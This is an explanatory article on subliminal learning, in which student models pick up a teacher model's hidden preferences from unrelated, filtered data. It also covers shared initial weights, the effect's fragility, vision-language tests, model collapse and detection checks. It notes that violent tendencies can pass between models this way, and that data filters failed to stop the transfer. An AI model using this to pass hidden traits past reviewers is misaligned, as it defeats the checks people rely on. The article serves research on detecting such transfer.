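The student then chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for control models, according to the Live Science report *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026). As the report's title suggests, violent tendencies can pass between models in a similar way. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and a smaller model in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The original model named cats in 3.1 percent of its answers, a student with a neutral teacher in 2.9 percent, and a student whose teacher favoured cats in 91.1 percent.

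Students may pick up the topic of a teacher's preference but not the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) also instructed some teachers to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, the students of these teachers named a cat in 39 percent of their answers, compared with 42 percent for students whose teachers loved cats.

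### Why the starting point matters

Suppose a teacher and a student network start with the same weights, and a small change d to the teacher's weights gives it a preference. For an unrelated input, let g list the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about the dot product g · d.

If training penalises the squared difference between the two outputs, one small step changes the student's weights by

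η(g · d)g

where η is a small positive number. To see how far this moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change, multiply it by d:

η(g · d)(g · d) = η(g · d)²

A square can't be negative, so the step moves the student in the teacher's direction or not at all, whatever the input is about.

For example, suppose the preference depends on the second of two weights, so d = (0, 1). If g = (3, 1) for a certain sequence of numbers, the teacher's output is 1 higher than the student's. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.3, 0.1). The change in the first weight doesn't affect the preference, but the second weight moves a tenth of the way to the teacher's value.

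If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, most of the difference between their outputs comes from differences between the networks that are unrelated to the teacher's preference. Reducing the difference in outputs won't necessarily move the student towards that preference.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks for handwritten digits. They trained a teacher network only to recognise digits, but gave it some extra outputs that had no meaning. They then trained a student network only to copy those extra outputs for pictures of random noise. Its training included no digits or labels, yet the student recognised 75 percent of digits if it had started from the same weights as the teacher. With different starting weights, it recognised 9.5 percent, about what guessing would give.

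The calculation above covers one small step, but real training takes thousands. Li and colleagues measured individual steps in the digit experiment and found that the movement towards the teacher's task was weak and noisy but stayed positive, so it accumulated.

The condition may be less strict for language models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects.

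### How fragile the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is too unstable to pass on behaviour dependably. LoRA, a common method, adapts a language model by training a small addition to its weights instead of the weights themselves. In their tests on open models, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

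The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction used in its training. Without that instruction, it named them in 13 percent, not much more than the original model's 9 percent.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found the effect in language models only with this kind of limited training. But LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the digit network, which didn't use it. It seems that the effect is real but its strength is hard to predict for a new system.

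### Does it happen with sensor data?

The closest experiments use models that process both pictures and text. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained teacher models to prefer pictures of a particular animal. The teachers then counted coloured shapes in other pictures and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. For four shapes, they had to write eight numbers between 25 and 49. The researchers kept only correct answers, so the student models learned from pictures of shapes with valid labels.

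In the strongest case, the student chose the panda from six animals 40.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent for a student with a neutral teacher. For preferences about faces, such as choosing people with hats, the effects ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and some could have been due to chance.

No one seems to have published a test of subliminal learning in a real sensor pipeline, such as one where a network labels scans to train another. The conditions for it could easily occur there, because developers often start several networks from the same public weights and use a large network's labels to train a smaller one. A shortcut in the large network might then pass to the small one even if every label is correct. The small effects in the shape experiment suggest that this transfer, if it happens, may often be weak.

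The mechanism doesn't affect ordinary statistics. For example, a program that counts forest pixels shares no weights with the network that labelled them, so it can't acquire the network's preferences this way.

### Losing information over generations

Training networks on other networks' output can also destroy information. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described *model collapse*, which happens when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the two stages they identified: models first lose rare cases, and later their outputs become much less varied than the original data.

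Suppose 1 percent of scans show a rare tumour, and each new model learns from 100 scans generated by the previous model. The chance that the first 100 scans contain no such tumour is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the tumour to learn from, and later models are unlikely to generate it again.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes model collapse from subliminal learning. Collapse makes models worse over many generations, whereas subliminal learning takes only one round of training and may leave the student as capable as before.

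*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied that collapse doesn't occur if developers add generated data to the original data instead of replacing them. A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average, and its sampling error has a variance of 1. If new data replace the old, these errors add up, and after 100 generations the variance is 100. If the data accumulate in equal batches, the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the data in generation k, so it adds only 1/k² to the variance:

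1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/10,000 ≈ 1.63

However many generations follow, the total stays below 1.65.

Other researchers are less optimistic. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that mixing in real data generally doesn't solve the problem unless the share of synthetic data is close to zero. *Position* (2025) counters that the share of real data can fall towards zero without the error growing indefinitely. The two papers are partly addressing different questions. In the example, keeping the original data stops the error from growing indefinitely, but the variance is still 63 percent higher than with the original data alone. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) concludes that accumulating data works for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models can still collapse badly.

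The example also assumes random errors, but preprocessing often produces systematic ones. Suppose each network learns the average boundary in its training data but draws its own boundaries one pixel further out. If new labels replace the old ones, the boundaries are 100 pixels too far out after 100 generations. If new labels are added to the old ones instead, the error is about 5 pixels and still growing slowly. Developers therefore need to keep the original labels or measurements in the training data and keep checking the networks' output against them.

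### Which checks find hidden information

Reading or filtering the data is the weakest check for hidden information. Cloud's filter removed everything except numbers, and Hatami's removed every wrong answer, but the filtered data still carried the preferences.

Researchers can check for a particular attribute by training a small model to predict it from the stored data, as Banerjee's group did with race. If the model succeeds, the data contains that information, but failure is much weaker evidence because a different model might find it. The test also requires labels for the attribute, so it can't reveal one that nobody thought of. Comparing results for different groups has the same limitation, but it measures the harm directly and works even if nobody knows how the model recovered the attribute.

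To check for traits passed on by another network, developers can compare the student with one trained on a neutral teacher's output. They need to test both under the conditions of actual use, because the student that named wolves in half its answers with its usual instruction looked almost normal without it.

Researchers can sometimes find a hidden trait without guessing it first. Amjith and colleagues compared a student's weights with those of the original model and translated the difference into words. This identified the trait in nearly every student, without access to the training data. The method requires both sets of weights, which someone who downloads only processed data won't have. It also works only if people have a word for what changed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding noise to the weights strengthened the effect, and warns that there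 may be no simple explanation to find if the relevant structure is itself noise.
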